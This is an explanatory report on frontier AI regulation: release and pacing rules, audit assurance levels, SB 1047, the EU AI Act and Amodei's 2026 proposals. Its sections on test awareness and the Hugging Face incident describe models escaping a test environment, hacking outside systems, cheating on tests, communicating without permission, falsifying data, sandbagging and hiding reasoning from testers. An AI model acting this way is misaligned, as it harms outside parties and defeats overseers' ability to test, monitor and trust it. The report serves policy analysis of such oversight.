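# Rules on testing and releasing AI systems, and rules that slow how fast they improve

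## How frontier models are built, used and released

Since 2023, legislators, researchers and AI companies have proposed rules for the most capable AI models that apply at different points in a model's life. A release rule sets out how a developer must test a model, have it audited (an outside check that the developer's safety practices match its description of them and that its claims are true) or get approval for it, before or after release. Release means making the model available to anyone outside the developer, and a release rule does not restrict development. A pacing rule slows the improvement of the most capable models, including unreleased ones, regardless of test results. A conditional development rule lets a company train a model or use it in-house only if the company meets a safety condition.

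These rules all concern frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Capability is what a model can do, measured by benchmarks or by the length of the tasks it completes. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, Google and Meta all build frontier models. Most of what happens to such a model happens before the public hears of it, and regulators have quite different options at each stage.

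### From first experiments to customers

Work on a model starts with research experiments, in which researchers train many small models to compare designs, data and learning methods. They then use the best options in larger models. From outside, these experiments look like any other activity in a data centre. A regulator could learn of them from the developer's records, or from an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with continuing, employee-like access to the company. Stopping these experiments would also stop a lot of ordinary computer science. They can also continue when later stages halt. Anthropic kept its small-scale research running while it delayed training its next large model, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

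In pretraining, the largest training run, the developer passes a very large body of text and other data through the model and adjusts its weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour, until it predicts the data well. This occupies a great many chips for weeks or months. A regulator could require notice of a run or forbid it from starting, because it has a start date and a company would struggle to hide it from whoever supplies the chips and power. The usual proposal is to regulate runs above a threshold of computation. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, says that most researchers took the total computation in a training run as a good proxy for a model's power. Developers can also postpone a run, as Anthropic did when it moved its next pretraining run from November 2026 to January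 2027. Mynavi News reports that the company will wait longer if its safety and security work is not ready by then.

A freshly pretrained model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant, so developers train it further. They use examples of good answers, people's judgements of the model's answers, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts practice tasks and a scoring program rewards success. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), gains in capability increasingly come from this stage and from letting a finished model use more computing power as it generates an output. A regulatory threshold based on pretraining therefore misses a growing part of the improvement. Further training also has no fixed end, since a developer can stop, use the model for a while and resume. Regulators could count all training computation together or have someone inspect the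 process. Anthropic's chief executive supports inspection. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) calls for embedded evaluators to help assess training pipelines as well as completed models.

The next stage is internal use, a developer's use of its own model, which can begin well before release and continue after it. Staff use the model to write code, run experiments and look for security holes. According to Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, models already write most of the code at major AI companies. Because internal use involves no launch or customers, a regulator would depend on notice from the developer, the developer's logs or an on-site evaluator. The regulator could still require a risk assessment before internal use begins, or allow the model to be used only for certain purposes. Models can also harm outsiders at this stage. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that two of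 its test models had escaped a lab environment, reached the open internet and hacked another company's internal system, according to Gold (2026) in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*.

Release is the easiest stage for regulators to see. A developer may keep the model's weights on its own servers and offer access through an app or a paid API, or it may publish the weights, which nobody can then recall. Officials have already intervened at this stage. Fortune (2026) reports that access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, stopped for several weeks in 2026 so that the company could comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that reliable testing before release has become harder, partly because models now more often distinguish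 a test from real use.

Once customers have the model, their use reveals misuse and accidents that no test anticipated, and a regulator can require incident reports or order a withdrawal. Customer use also brings in money to buy more chips for further development, and it exposes the model to distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of a more capable one. The Indian Express reports that Amodei wants measures to stop Chinese companies from cheaply replicating frontier systems in this way.

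These stages overlap, and a developer can hold back one without the others. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* lists separate delays at Anthropic in late 2026 to the pretraining of its next model, the full internal deployment of a frontier model, and the general release of new frontier models.

### Compute and its three uses

Compute means the specialised chips, and the time on them, that developers use to train, study and run models. A frontier developer uses compute to serve customers, to do capability research and to do safety research. Each answer to a customer takes some chip time. Capability research covers the experiments and training runs that make models able to do more. Safety research covers evaluations (tests of what a model can do or how it behaves), the study of what goes on inside a model, and alignment, which means getting a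 model's behaviour to match what its developers intend.

Much of the same hardware can be used for capability research, safety research and serving customers. A company that postpones a release may have spare chips that customers would have used, and a release rule doesn't stop it from using them for capability research. In *The problem with slowing down AI*, by the news agency AP, Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute suggested that governments could limit AI companies' access to the electricity and water that data centres need. This blunter measure would probably slow capability research, but it would also restrict safety research and customer service.

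A rule that covers only capability research would be hard to apply because much of that work also improves safety. Training a model to follow instructions reliably, for example, makes it both safer and more useful. Anthropic's experiment with a waiting period, a fixed time in which a developer may not use a new model to build more capable successors, depends on separating the two kinds of research. During the wait, the company will still use the model for security and safety research if it judges internal use safe. Somebody therefore has to classify each project, which can't be done from total compute use alone. Anthropic has also begun to require tightly restricted computing clusters for training and running its most sensitive models, Mynavi News reports. It did this for security, but the restriction might also help an inspector identify which machines to check.

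### Recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI models to build more capable AI models, which then do the same. It comes in degrees. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how people at the company wrote code and documents by hand in its first years, copied short snippets out of chatbots from about 2023, and worked from 2025 with coding agents that could write and edit whole files. In full recursive self-improvement, models design and train their successors with no human involvement.

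That has not happened. On 30 November 2026, Amodei's view was that people still need to follow what a model is doing, and step in, when it works on its successor, though he thought this could soon change. But a partial version already exists. The Straits Times reported that METR published findings in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. METR is a nonprofit that assesses frontier models and has worked with Anthropic as an independent evaluator since October.

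How alarming is a doubling? It depends on whether the speed-up itself grows. Suppose people working alone would need twelve months to produce each new generation of model (the numbers are only an illustration). With a constant doubling of speed, a generation arrives every six months, which is fast but regular. If each generation instead doubles the speed again, the gaps shrink to six months, then three, then six weeks, and however many generations follow, all of them fit inside one year:

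6 + 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 12 months

No real case would be this neat. A pretraining run takes time however good its designers are, and the supply of chips does not grow on its own. But a single measurement of "nearly twice as fast" fits either account, so a second and third measurement would be useful before relying on either.

A developer can run this loop without releasing any of the models. It can train model A, use A to help develop model B, and use B to help develop model C, while the public is still using A's predecessor. A release rule would apply to whichever model eventually came out, and by then a fault in A that nobody had time to study might have passed into B and C. Internal use has therefore become the centre of the argument about pacing, though earlier debates about AI products could mostly ignore it. Amodei gave recursive self-improvement and the OpenAI incident of July as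 his two reasons for wanting to slow down.

### How testing and pacing came to share a name

Calls to slow AI and calls to audit it have been made together from the start. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, regardless of any test results. It also asked for outside experts to audit new safety protocols, and for a wider system of auditing and certification. It quoted with approval an OpenAI statement that paired independent review before training future systems with a limit on the growth of compute for creating new ones. Unlike a review, which can end in permission, such a limit binds even a developer whose models pass every test.

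More than 30,000 people signed the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause (Aguirre, *The Pause Letter*, 2024). The pause never happened, and by that September the campaign was calling for regulation (Future of Life Institute, *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation*, 2023). Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones.

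"Pacing" became the favoured word in July 2026. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted the means to slow down but set no date for doing so. Their concern was the automation of AI research, which involves using models inside companies. Yet they introduced the request as building on existing work "to monitor frontier model releases", and news coverage made the request less clear still. The headline of Gold's report for CNN described them as calling for a slowdown. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) grouped pausing with pacing, referring to "an AI pause or pacing mechanism". In *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*,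 Metz and Ghaffary, writing for Bloomberg, linked the petition to calls by Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind for a watchdog to vet models, which is much closer to a release rule. One supporter, the newsletter writer thezvi, complained in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that opponents were ignoring the differences between pacing and a pause, and between preparing to act and acting.

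In his September essay, Amodei called for a slowdown but described it in two ways. He first says that companies must slow the pace at which they improve capabilities, which is a pacing rule. He then explains that pacing means companies should "take adequate time to align and safeguard their models", with outside evaluators to confirm it, which is a safety condition. The first of his three steps, embedded evaluators, slows nothing by itself, but he values it because it would let outsiders verify any pacing commitment. AP still listed it first among the things tech leaders want a slowdown to entail. In the same report, Altman said progress should be slower than it could be and that safety measures such as monitoring "have significant costs". On that reading, any safety duty that is burdensome enough would count as pacing.

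On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law that combines testing rules, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and a fifth principle he calls pacing the frontier. The name is confusing. As Mynavi News describes it, the principle is a conditional development rule that would let authorities block training or deployment when a model falls short of the safety standard for its capability. The waiting period, listed under speed limits, is the part that would slow improvement whatever the tests show. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) uses "pacing the frontier" to mean curbing risks before models reach the public. Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares that position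 to easing from 90 to 85 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver needs to stop the car.

### Sorting the rules

Since the labels are unreliable, the table below sorts rules by what they do. The scheme is this report's own, and no law or proposal uses it. The rows separate rules on release from rules on development, which here includes internal use. The columns separate rules whose effect depends on a safety result from rules that apply regardless. A finding that a model can break into computer systems counts as a safety result. A threshold such as "more powerful than GPT-4" does not, because it only determines which models a rule covers. Audits and embedded evaluators don't belong to any one cell, because rules in all four could use the information they provide. A single law can fall into several cells, as one based on Amodei's outline would.

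| | Depends on a safety result | Applies regardless of any result |
|---|---|---|
| **Acts on release** | Release rule: the developer may release a model only after it passes a test, an audit or an approval | Release rule with a fixed term: for example, a set delay before every release, however well the model tests |
| **Acts on development** | Conditional development rule: training or internal use may go ahead only if the developer meets a safety condition | Pacing rule: for example, the six-month training pause of the 2023 letter, or a waiting period |

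## Testing, auditing and release rules

A release rule has four parts: a trigger, a checker, a standard, and a consequence for developers that fail. For example, a rule might require an accredited laboratory (the checker) to test every new frontier model before its developer offers it to customers (the trigger). If the laboratory finds that the model gives substantial help with building a biological weapon (the standard), the developer may not release it until it has fixed the problem (the consequence). Changing one part can produce a very different rule. If the developer does its own testing and only has to publish the results, the rule becomes a duty of disclosure.

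### Evaluation, audit, certification and approval

An evaluation tests the model. OpenAI released its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that before the release, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, ran a near-final version through six simulated environments. An evaluation's findings do not by themselves oblige anyone to act.

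An audit examines the developer. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that auditors should have deep access to non-public information, and should use it to check the developer's claims and measure its systems and practices against relevant standards. For example, an auditor might rerun some of the developer's capability tests and confirm that staff followed the release procedure for a particular model.

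Certification is a formal finding that a product or company meets a set standard. The EU AI Act requires something similar, a conformity assessment, before a high-risk system can go into use. Approval also gives the regulator a veto. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, define approval regulation as a regime in which a regulator requires a firm to run tests before a step such as release, then uses the results to decide whether the firm may take that step. Their main example is drug approval. They argue that testing and veto strengthen each other, because a firm that cannot sell without permission will run the tests the regulator wants, in the way the regulator wants.

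### From publishing results to recalling a model

Under the weakest rules, a developer publishes its own test results. Outsiders can criticise the results, but Brundage and colleagues point out that outsiders usually can't tell whether the company softened or withheld bad findings. A somewhat stronger rule makes developers send results to the government, as a 2023 US executive order did for certain tests. Officials then know more but still cannot stop a release. A mandatory outside audit gives officials, and possibly the public, a second opinion. The next strongest rule requires certification before a system can be sold, followed by a rule that requires approval from officials who can veto its release.

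A regulator may also have the power to withdraw a model after release. This power doesn't clearly belong at the top of the scale, because a regulator could have it without being able to block a launch, and because withdrawal comes too late to prevent the harm that prompted it. Withdrawal also doesn't work for models whose weights have been published, so for those models only the decision before release matters.

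Strength in this sense depends on the consequence of a check, not on how much the checker knows. An auditor with years of access may have no power except to write a report, and so be a weaker check than a regulator who has a veto but may have seen only three days of test results.

### What an auditor can know

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how far a reader can rely on an audit.

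| Level | What the auditor sees | What the auditor can conclude | What the auditor can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited: usually a few weeks | Query access to several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents; some key staff | The system has no glaring problems, for example no sign in three weeks of testing that it reliably helps with novel cyberattacks | Abilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed models; any concealment |
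| AAL-2, moderate: months | Partial access to the workings of key systems; samples of training logs; compute records; past incidents; staff across several departments | The company's own tests hold up, and staff followed the release procedure | Problems in areas outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high: years | Full access to all models; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any system or decision | The company has no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; collusion; tampered chips |
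| AAL-4, very high: continuous | Tamper-evident logs; checks on the hardware; inspections at short notice by several independent teams | The company is complying, even on the assumption that it wants to cheat | Wholly new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

The main divide is between AAL-2 and AAL-3. At AAL-1 and AAL-2, an auditor can find mistakes and sloppiness but will probably not catch a company that lies. At AAL-1, the auditor accepts most of what the company says without checking it. From AAL-3 up, the auditor looks for deception, and someone other than the company has to pay for the audit. AAL-4 borrows from the verification of arms control treaties, and according to the proposal, governments may need it to check an agreement between the United States and China.

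They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by mid-year. They thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 might be ready in early and late 2027 respectively if serious investment began soon, but they label those two dates as uncertain. Several of them also work for organisations that assess AI companies, including METR and Apollo Research, so they know the practical obstacles but also have an interest in demand for audits.

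Their other main recommendation is to audit the whole company, because an auditor who assesses one model correctly can still misjudge the company's overall risk. A company may have a well-behaved public model and a riskier research model that staff use with wider permissions. It may change the tools or filters around a model after the audit. Components that are safe separately may be unsafe together, and a company with a secure public service may store its model weights carelessly. A release rule that covers only the model about to launch does not address any of these problems.

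### Rules for the model, the use or the developer

A legislature also has to decide what a rule covers. It can cover models with certain properties, such as the amount of computation used to train them. It can cover uses, such as hiring or medical diagnosis, regardless of the model. Or it can cover developers of a certain size and apply to all their work on frontier AI.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, favour regulating the developer rather than the model. Their main evidence against model-based rules is what happened after SB 1047, a California bill that would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Shortly after the governor vetoed it in September 2024, OpenAI released o1, which gained much of its ability after pretraining. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and would almost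 certainly have fallen below the threshold. Even counting the computation is difficult, because it is unclear, for example, whether a small model counts if the company used a covered model to discover its design. Lawmakers could settle such questions, but each answer would give developers a new threshold to stay just under.

Use-based rules initially put the work of compliance on hospitals, banks and other users rather than on the developer. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that these rules can still burden development, because expensive compliance discourages customers. Such rules also do little about a model that causes harm before it has any customers.

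A developer-based rule might apply to any company that spends more than a set sum on AI research each year. It could then cover staff access to secrets or the sabotage of internal systems, which are not properties of a model. This fits well with auditing whole companies, though the agreement is not fully independent, since Ball and Ramakrishnan both co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*. A spending trigger might also miss a small company that cheaply distils a leading model.

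### What drug and aircraft makers may do before approval

A drug company can create a molecule and study it in the laboratory and in animals without permission to sell it. Before the company can give the drug to people in the United States, Carpenter and Ezell explain, the drug needs Investigational New Drug status from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The company then tests for basic toxicity, usually in healthy volunteers, and for safety and effectiveness in patients. The FDA follows these trials on roughly the same schedule as the company. To market the drug, the company needs a second permission, based on a very large file of results. Afterwards the FDA can require more trials, collect reports of side effects, change the label or take the drug off the market.

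Aircraft makers work under a similar arrangement. In the United States, a manufacturer can design an airliner, build a prototype and test its parts on the ground without approval of the finished design. To fly the prototype, the manufacturer needs an experimental certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which limits who may be aboard and where the plane may fly. To put the design into service, the manufacturer needs a type certificate, which requires showing that the design meets published safety standards. Each aircraft then needs its own airworthiness certificate. The FAA can still ground a model already in service, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019.

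So in both industries the regulator steps in well before sale, once a test could hurt people. Permission to market a drug is a release rule, while permission to start human trials falls under conditional development rules in the table that sorts the rules.

An October 2026 commentary in Observer uses the drug analogy to argue that governments or industry should pace release and leave research alone. Investment in chips and data centres would continue, and laboratories would keep developing more advanced models, but each new model would go through thorough checks of safety, security and reliability before it became widely available. A regulator or an industry body with independent testers could run the checks. The proposal has the advantages of keeping the benefits of research and putting the decision at the stage that officials can see most easily. But the drug analogy only partly supports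 the proposal, which leaves out the permission that a drug company needs before its first human trial. Rules closer to drug regulation would restrict some experiments as well as sales.

Carpenter and Ezell question whether drug-style approval would suit frontier AI. They argue that approval works for drugs because the regulator can identify the product, a molecule, knows most of what could go wrong, such as liver damage, and has statistics for measuring it. The regulator can also see that a trial is taking place, and a company would struggle to develop and sell a drug in secret. Another of their conditions is a manageable number of firms, which frontier AI meets fairly well, since Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten in the United States. Frontier AI does badly on the other conditions because a model changes with every round of training and every new tool, nobody has a settled list of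 the possible harms, and a company can use a model internally for months without outsiders knowing. Carpenter and Ezell don't rule out approval, but they think regulators would first need to experiment with other rules and better tests.

### When a model recognises a test

Any release rule with a safety standard assumes that a test can show how a model will behave in use. That assumption has become weaker. Astra writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers, and testers can search this text for remarks that the situation looks like a test. OpenAI reports that, at a high setting for reasoning effort, Apollo found such remarks in 41.1% of Astra's samples, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. At the maximum setting, Astra's figure was 50.6%.

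Astra otherwise did well in Apollo's tests. In one simulated research task, it falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 36 of 100. But Apollo judged that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment, because Astra showed so much awareness of being tested and the testing lasted only three days.

OpenAI's own simulation found lower rates of test awareness, probably because it was built from ordinary work. The company took 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to models and asked Astra and Sol to each produce the next step. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of cases and Sol's in 2.8%. After OpenAI excluded every case in which either model voiced awareness, Astra still drew about 57% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol. This is decent evidence that Astra behaves better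 than Sol at such work, though the models may have been aware of a test without writing it down. As the newsletter Transformer noted, Astra writes down less of its reasoning than earlier models, so its true rate of awareness may be higher than measured. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra's reasoning is less likely to contain incriminating information than Sol's.

Test awareness can also make a failure hard to interpret. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Astra simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. In its reasoning, Astra often considered that the whole environment might be fake. If Astra attacks only when it has correctly identified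 a simulation, the result is weaker evidence of how it would behave in real use. But the institute pointed to earlier incidents in which other companies' models wrongly described real systems as simulated and then went ahead.

Tests of capability are more reliable, because a model that finds a new security flaw has shown that it can, whether or not it recognised the test. Their weakness is that a model can deliberately underperform, and OpenAI found that Astra could do this undetected when testers told it to.

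A release rule therefore has to cover inconclusive results. If the developer may release unless the checker finds a fault, test awareness works in the developer's favour, but if the developer must show that the model is safe, an inconclusive result blocks the release, perhaps for a long time. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, says OpenAI released Astra even though its testers had told the company they could not tell whether the model was safe. Apollo's statement was slightly narrower, as it concerned only its own results, and OpenAI had other tests to rely on. Still, OpenAI could release the model after an outside tester had called its own findings inconclusive.

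### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI models that had escaped from an OpenAI test hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The models, working as agents that can take actions on a computer, also broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI was testing their hacking ability with some of the usual safeguards off. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were mainly trying to cheat by finding the answers to their test. Agents that should have worked separately shared information and divided up the work. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot".

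The harm came mainly from a research model for internal use, which OpenAI (2026) said in an update it had never intended to release. A release rule would not have applied, however strict its standard, because there would have been no release to trigger it. The Observer proposal has the same gap, because the harm happened during a safety test, at a stage the proposal would leave unrestricted.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI missed several warning signs or failed to act on them. One team noticed agents communicating without permission and reaching the internet in late May, but the managers who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not understand how significant this was. An AAL-1 audit of a model about to launch would almost certainly have missed the May episode too. An AAL-2 auditor, who reads incident records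 and interviews staff in several departments, might have heard about it if the sampled records or interviews happened to cover it. An AAL-3 auditor would have been monitoring continuously and could have followed it up.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt later carried out an outside check, described in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They worked on OpenAI's premises for six days to form their own view of what the agents did. But OpenAI asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excludes the signs in May and a further intrusion into OpenAI's own systems from 13 to 19 July. The investigation was serious, but OpenAI chose its limits, which an AAL-3 auditor would not have to accept.

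### One-off tests and continuing oversight

In *We don't imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime*, the computer scientist Stoica (2026) argues that regulators have relied too heavily on tests before release. To certify a general-purpose model in advance, a tester would have to anticipate every task, tool and setting, including tools that do not exist yet. He prefers a safety management system in which independent assessors keep monitoring AI in real-world use, companies report and fix problems, and duties grow with an AI system's autonomy and reach. Testing before release would remain as a baseline. Stoica co-founded and chairs several technology companies, including Databricks, and his scheme would probably delay their products less than an approval regime would, but his point about unforeseen uses is valid regardless.

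The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development* draws nearly the opposite conclusion from similar facts. It agrees that dangerous behaviour may appear only after release, and cites research in which cheap further training removed a model's safeguards. But it warns that someone could steal a dangerous model before launch, so it argues that governments should act before developers build the riskiest systems. Oversight that starts at deployment is too late to prevent such a theft and, on Stoica's description, would have been too late for Hugging Face.

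A better defence of testing at the point of release is that continuing oversight tends to find harm only after it has begun. That is tolerable for a faulty billing assistant, but much less so for help with a biological weapon. A regulator that gives up its veto also loses leverage. In Carpenter and Ezell's account, drug companies cooperate with the FDA partly because they need its permission for their next products too, and an AI developer that releases a new model every few months would have at least as strong a reason to cooperate. Longer monitoring also does not guarantee that overseers learn more, if models' written reasoning becomes less informative with each generation.

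Stoica and the defenders of release testing are fairly close, since he keeps the tests and they can accept monitoring. They disagree about how long a passed test should remain valid. Brundage and colleagues suggest matching each check to how fast its subject changes, with a deep review of management and safety culture once or twice a year, an extra review after a new release or serious incident, and automated monitoring of model behaviour. A finding would lapse when the conditions behind it no longer held. Under a release rule that worked this way, a developer could lose its permission after adding a powerful new tool to an approved model. The rule would still not cover a model like the one behind the July incident unless internal use also triggered a check and failing the check could stop that use. With those additions, the rule would restrict development too.

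## Audit proposals with powers of enforcement

Since 2023, legislators in the United States and the European Union have written audit regimes in which a bad result, or a refusal to cooperate, can cost a developer money or hold back its model. Most apply at release, but a few also cover training or internal use, where the Hugging Face incident began.

### From a licensing plan to SB 1047

In September 2023, US senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a one-page framework for an AI law. Companies would have to register with a new independent oversight body and get a licence if they developed sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models used for high-risk purposes, such as facial recognition. To qualify, they would need programmes for managing risk, testing models before deployment and reporting incidents. The body would have the power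 to audit any applicant.

The power to refuse a licence looks like a strong sanction. But the one-page plan leaves a lot open, including what the auditors could see, who would pay for them, and whether a company could keep training while it waited for a licence. The senators did not turn the plan into a bill, and their later proposal was narrower.

California's SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, was far more detailed. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million to train. From 2026, each developer would have had to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it was obeying the law. The developer would have chosen and paid the auditor, but would also have had to show the auditor unredacted material, publish a redacted version of the report, and give the state's attorney general the full report on request.

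Before training a model, the developer needed cybersecurity protections, a written safety protocol and a way to shut the model down completely. After training, it could not use the model, even internally, if there was an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. This ban exempted training and reasonable testing, but staff could not have used such a model to write the company's code or design its successor. The exemption would probably have covered a test like the one that led to the Hugging Face break-in, although the developer would still have had to secure the model and be able to shut it down.

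The attorney general could have sued developers that broke the law and asked a court for an injunction. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30% for a repeat violation. For a model just above the $100 million threshold, the maximum penalty for a first violation would have been about $10 million.

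Both houses of the legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he wrote that the bill could give the public a "false sense of security" because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, and smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored how people used a model and applied strict standards even to the basic functions of a large system. He wanted rules based more firmly on evidence about what AI systems could do.

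The case of o1-mini gives some support to Newsom's point about size. His point about use is weaker, because rules based on use would miss an incident like the Hugging Face break-in. His message did not criticise the audits, but California's next attempt, Wiener's SB 53, which Newsom signed in 2025, does not require them. *United States*, a survey of the new rules by the lawyer Jonathan Tam, describes SB 53 as requiring large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents.

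### The 2025 Senate bill and the EU's powers

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. The bill would have the Department of Energy test models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so developers would neither choose nor pay the main tester. The department could demand the code, training data and weights, which is more than most private auditors have had. It would test for the risk that a model escapes human control or helps an adversary. It would also have to draw up options for dealing with artificial superintelligence, possibly including nationalisation.

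Under the bill, a developer that released a model without taking part in the programme would pay at least $1 million a day. The ban on release applies to developers that refuse to take part or withhold information, so a developer whose model did badly could still release it unless Congress passed further legislation. The bill, which has not become law, does not restrict training or internal use.

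The European Union's written rules go further than those of any American government. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

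The Commission can demand documents and can evaluate a model itself or through independent experts it appoints. It can ask for access through an API or by other technical means, including source code. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce that risk, restrict sales of the model in the EU, or withdraw or recall it. A developer that refuses access or ignores such a demand faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

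The Commission chooses when to investigate, and the rules do not require routine outside audits. A voluntary code of practice partly fills this gap. Developers that sign it agree to bring in external evaluators for their riskiest models, with exceptions such as when they cannot find a qualified one. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and Meta refused.

The EU's remedies all concern the market. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on sale, so the Commission could force a model off the European market while its developer kept training the next one in California. It is less clear whether the Act covers a developer's internal use of a model. One of its recitals, which guide interpretation but are not binding, states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties, and a determined Commission might rely on it. But the Commission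 has had its powers only since August, and nobody knows how boldly it will use them.

### State laws in Illinois and California

Illinois has introduced the kind of audit requirement that California dropped. Tam reports that annual independent compliance audits will begin there in 2028. A compliance audit checks whether a developer has done what the law and its own plans require, which is easier to establish than whether a model is safe. In his June 2026 essay, Amodei lists the Illinois law, SB 315, among the transparency laws that Anthropic helped pass. He distinguishes these from the binding rules he thinks governments now need, which would let officials block a model.

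In 2026 California also enacted SB 813 and AB 1405, which deal more with auditors than with developers. The original version of SB 813, which state senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would have had the attorney general approve private bodies to certify developers that asked for it. In return, certified developers would have had a defence in lawsuits over injuries or damage that their models caused. AB 1405, by Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, is about the quality of auditors. Her original bill made them enrol with a state agency before doing audits that state law requires, barred them from auditing companies in which they had a financial interest, and let the public report misconduct.

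In those versions, neither bill required developers to have an audit. McNerney's original incentive could also lead companies to choose lenient certifiers, because they would pick their own and gain legal protection by passing. Amodei now opposes this sort of protection, and Mynavi News reports that he wants companies that comply with AI rules to stay liable for harm they cause through lack of care.

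### Amodei's proposals of June and November 2026

In his June essay, Amodei argued that transparency had been the right aim in 2023 and 2024, when nobody knew what form the risks would take or how to test for them. A law written then might have imposed pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. He thought Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with serious implications for cybersecurity, had changed this, and he now took the FAA as his example for regulation.

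Under Amodei's proposal, models above a compute threshold would have to be tested by a qualified third party in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three risks. The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. If the tests pointed to an unacceptable risk, the government could block the release or reverse it. Amodei wanted to limit this power to the four areas and add protections against political favouritism, because a government could also use the threat of blocking a model against a company it dislikes. The essay leaves open who would pay.

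The June plan has a gap. If the tests showed that a model could dangerously speed up AI research, the government could keep it from customers, but the developer could still use it for that research.

The first three of his November principles would close much of this gap. As Diario TI summarises them, the law would cover only frontier companies, and each would have to assess alignment, monitoring and security whenever it started training a new frontier model, started using one internally or released one. Government agencies or licensed third parties would then test for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and national security risks. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk. The third principle would require every frontier company to accept embedded evaluators, modelled on banking supervision. Covering companies rather than models above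 a threshold also fits Ball and Ramakrishnan's case for regulating the developer.

According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), Amodei argued for making these measures compulsory because even one company backing out of its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public. This is a better argument for regulation than the usual one about bad companies, because it holds even if most companies behave well.

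### Bills before Congress

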